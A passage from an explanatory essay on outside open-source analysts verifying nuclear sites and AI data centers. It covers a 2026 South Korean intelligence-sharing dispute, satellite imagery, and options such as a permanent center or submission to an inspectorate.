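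A dispute in South Korea shows that officials can get into trouble even when they repeat something already public. On March 6, 2026, Unification Minister Chung Dong-young told parliament that North Korea was enriching uranium at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong, and cited Rafael Grossi of the IAEA. But The Straits Times' *South Korea says not aware of US protest over minister’s remarks* reports that Grossi had named only the first two. The United States reportedly treated the remark as a leak. Antena 3's *Un ministru a spus public că în Coreea de Nord*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Guardian, cites a South Korean military official as saying that the United States withheld some satellite intelligence on North Korea from early April but kept sharing information on missile activity.

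Chung said he had relied on public research, including a 2016 report by the Institute for Science and International Security. That report described a suspected early centrifuge research site near an air base in the Kusong area, but called the identification preliminary. In October he added that he had first mentioned Kusong as a lawmaker in July 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Unification minister rejects blame for US alliance tensions* (2026). Park (2026) reports in *Intel sharing one of most difficult issues in US-South Korean ties* that South Korea's ambassador in Washington confirmed that month that the United States had raised concerns about his remarks. South Korean officials still disagreed about what had caused the restrictions and how serious they were, Oh (2026) reports in *South Korean officials can’t agree on why US curbed intel sharing*.

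The Dong-Ilbo's *A costly intel slip tests alliance trust* (2026) argued that a senior official's disclosure differs from open-source analysis and can expose intelligence sources or methods. The objection is fair because the public record contains many claims about North Korean sites, and a minister who repeats one may seem to confirm that his intelligence service believes it.

The objection applies much less to an outside group with no access to secrets. A minister could also reduce the risk by citing the exact document and repeating its caveats. Chung credited the wrong source and presented a preliminary finding as fact. Better citations might not have prevented the dispute, though. South Korean newspapers reported that the US government had several other complaints, including one about a plan to give South Korea control over access to the demilitarized zone.

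Outside analysts could be most useful to countries that have few satellites or depend on an ally for intelligence. Even South Korea, which has a large military, lost information when Washington restricted its access to US intelligence. But Washington could also ask American companies to withhold the commercial images that might replace that intelligence, as it did during the Iran war.

European satellites would reduce that risk. The War Zone reports that Roderick Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute found the silo field near Ordos in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. A small country could use such images to follow the construction of a data center, but it would need people who could judge the analysis. Ulrich and colleagues warn that governments will have to sort through more and more conflicting claims.

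Outside analysts can also examine their own governments and companies in public, which intelligence agencies have little reason to do. Many experts told Kim and Smith that the CSIS report on North Korea's bases disproved Trump's claim that "total denuclearization" had already started. In Memphis, a law center and its photographers documented gas turbines that xAI was running without a permit.

Outside analysts scrutinize open countries the most, so they know far more about Colossus than about Horinger. An American official might reasonably complain that their work gives China a free guide to American data centers and reveals much less about Chinese ones.

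China has its own satellites and can read American permits, so the guide probably gives it little new information, but the photographs gave residents of Memphis evidence they could take to regulators. If the United States and China agreed to limit their data centers, outside analysts would probably catch an American violation sooner than a Chinese one. Governments would need declarations and inspections on both sides to correct for this imbalance.

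### Three ways to organize the work

Outside groups could continue to publish on their own, build a permanent center or submit their findings to an official inspectorate.

| Arrangement | Closest existing example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal publication | The 2021 reports on China's silos | Fast, and needs nobody's permission | No one has to respond or keep the work going |
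| Permanent center | Epoch AI's data center database | Consistent methods and records over many years | Depends on donors or customers |
| Submission to inspectors | Information that organizations volunteer to the IAEA | Inspectors can compare it with declarations and ask for access | Needs an agreement and an inspectorate |

Informal publication works well for a striking find such as a silo field, which other analysts will rush to check. It works less well for AI data centers, because analysts have to recheck each site every few months as buildings open and owners replace chips. A permanent center could do that routine work and keep a public record of its errors, so governments would know how far to trust the center.

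A center could rely on several donors and image suppliers in different countries to guard against losing any one of them. That would also help if a government funding the center discouraged it from examining that government's AI programs.

Submitting findings to an inspectorate would make it easier to handle sensitive details. An analyst could send inspectors the exact location of a suspicious site without telling the public or the owner which feature revealed it. States' declarations to the IAEA are confidential, and Krawec suggests keeping AI hardware inventories confidential too. But confidentiality would prevent other analysts from catching mistakes, as they did with the Syrian textile mill. Inspectors could publish the finding once they had visited the site or the owner had refused to let them in.

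A government can also block an official body more easily than a private center, as Russia did when it used its veto to end the UN panel on North Korea. A private center would have survived the veto, although Russia and China could have ignored its findings just as easily.

For now, there is no AI inspectorate to receive such reports. Krawec writes that no international body regulates AI and that there are no formal standards for verifying AI development. The measures in the European Union's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models are voluntary. An unannounced data center found by an outsider may therefore not break any international commitment.

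National laws give outside analysts more to check. A restricted chip in China may be evidence that someone violated American export rules, and a gas turbine without a permit may violate air pollution law. A new analysis center could start with cases like these, because a regulator or court can already demand records that outsiders cannot see.
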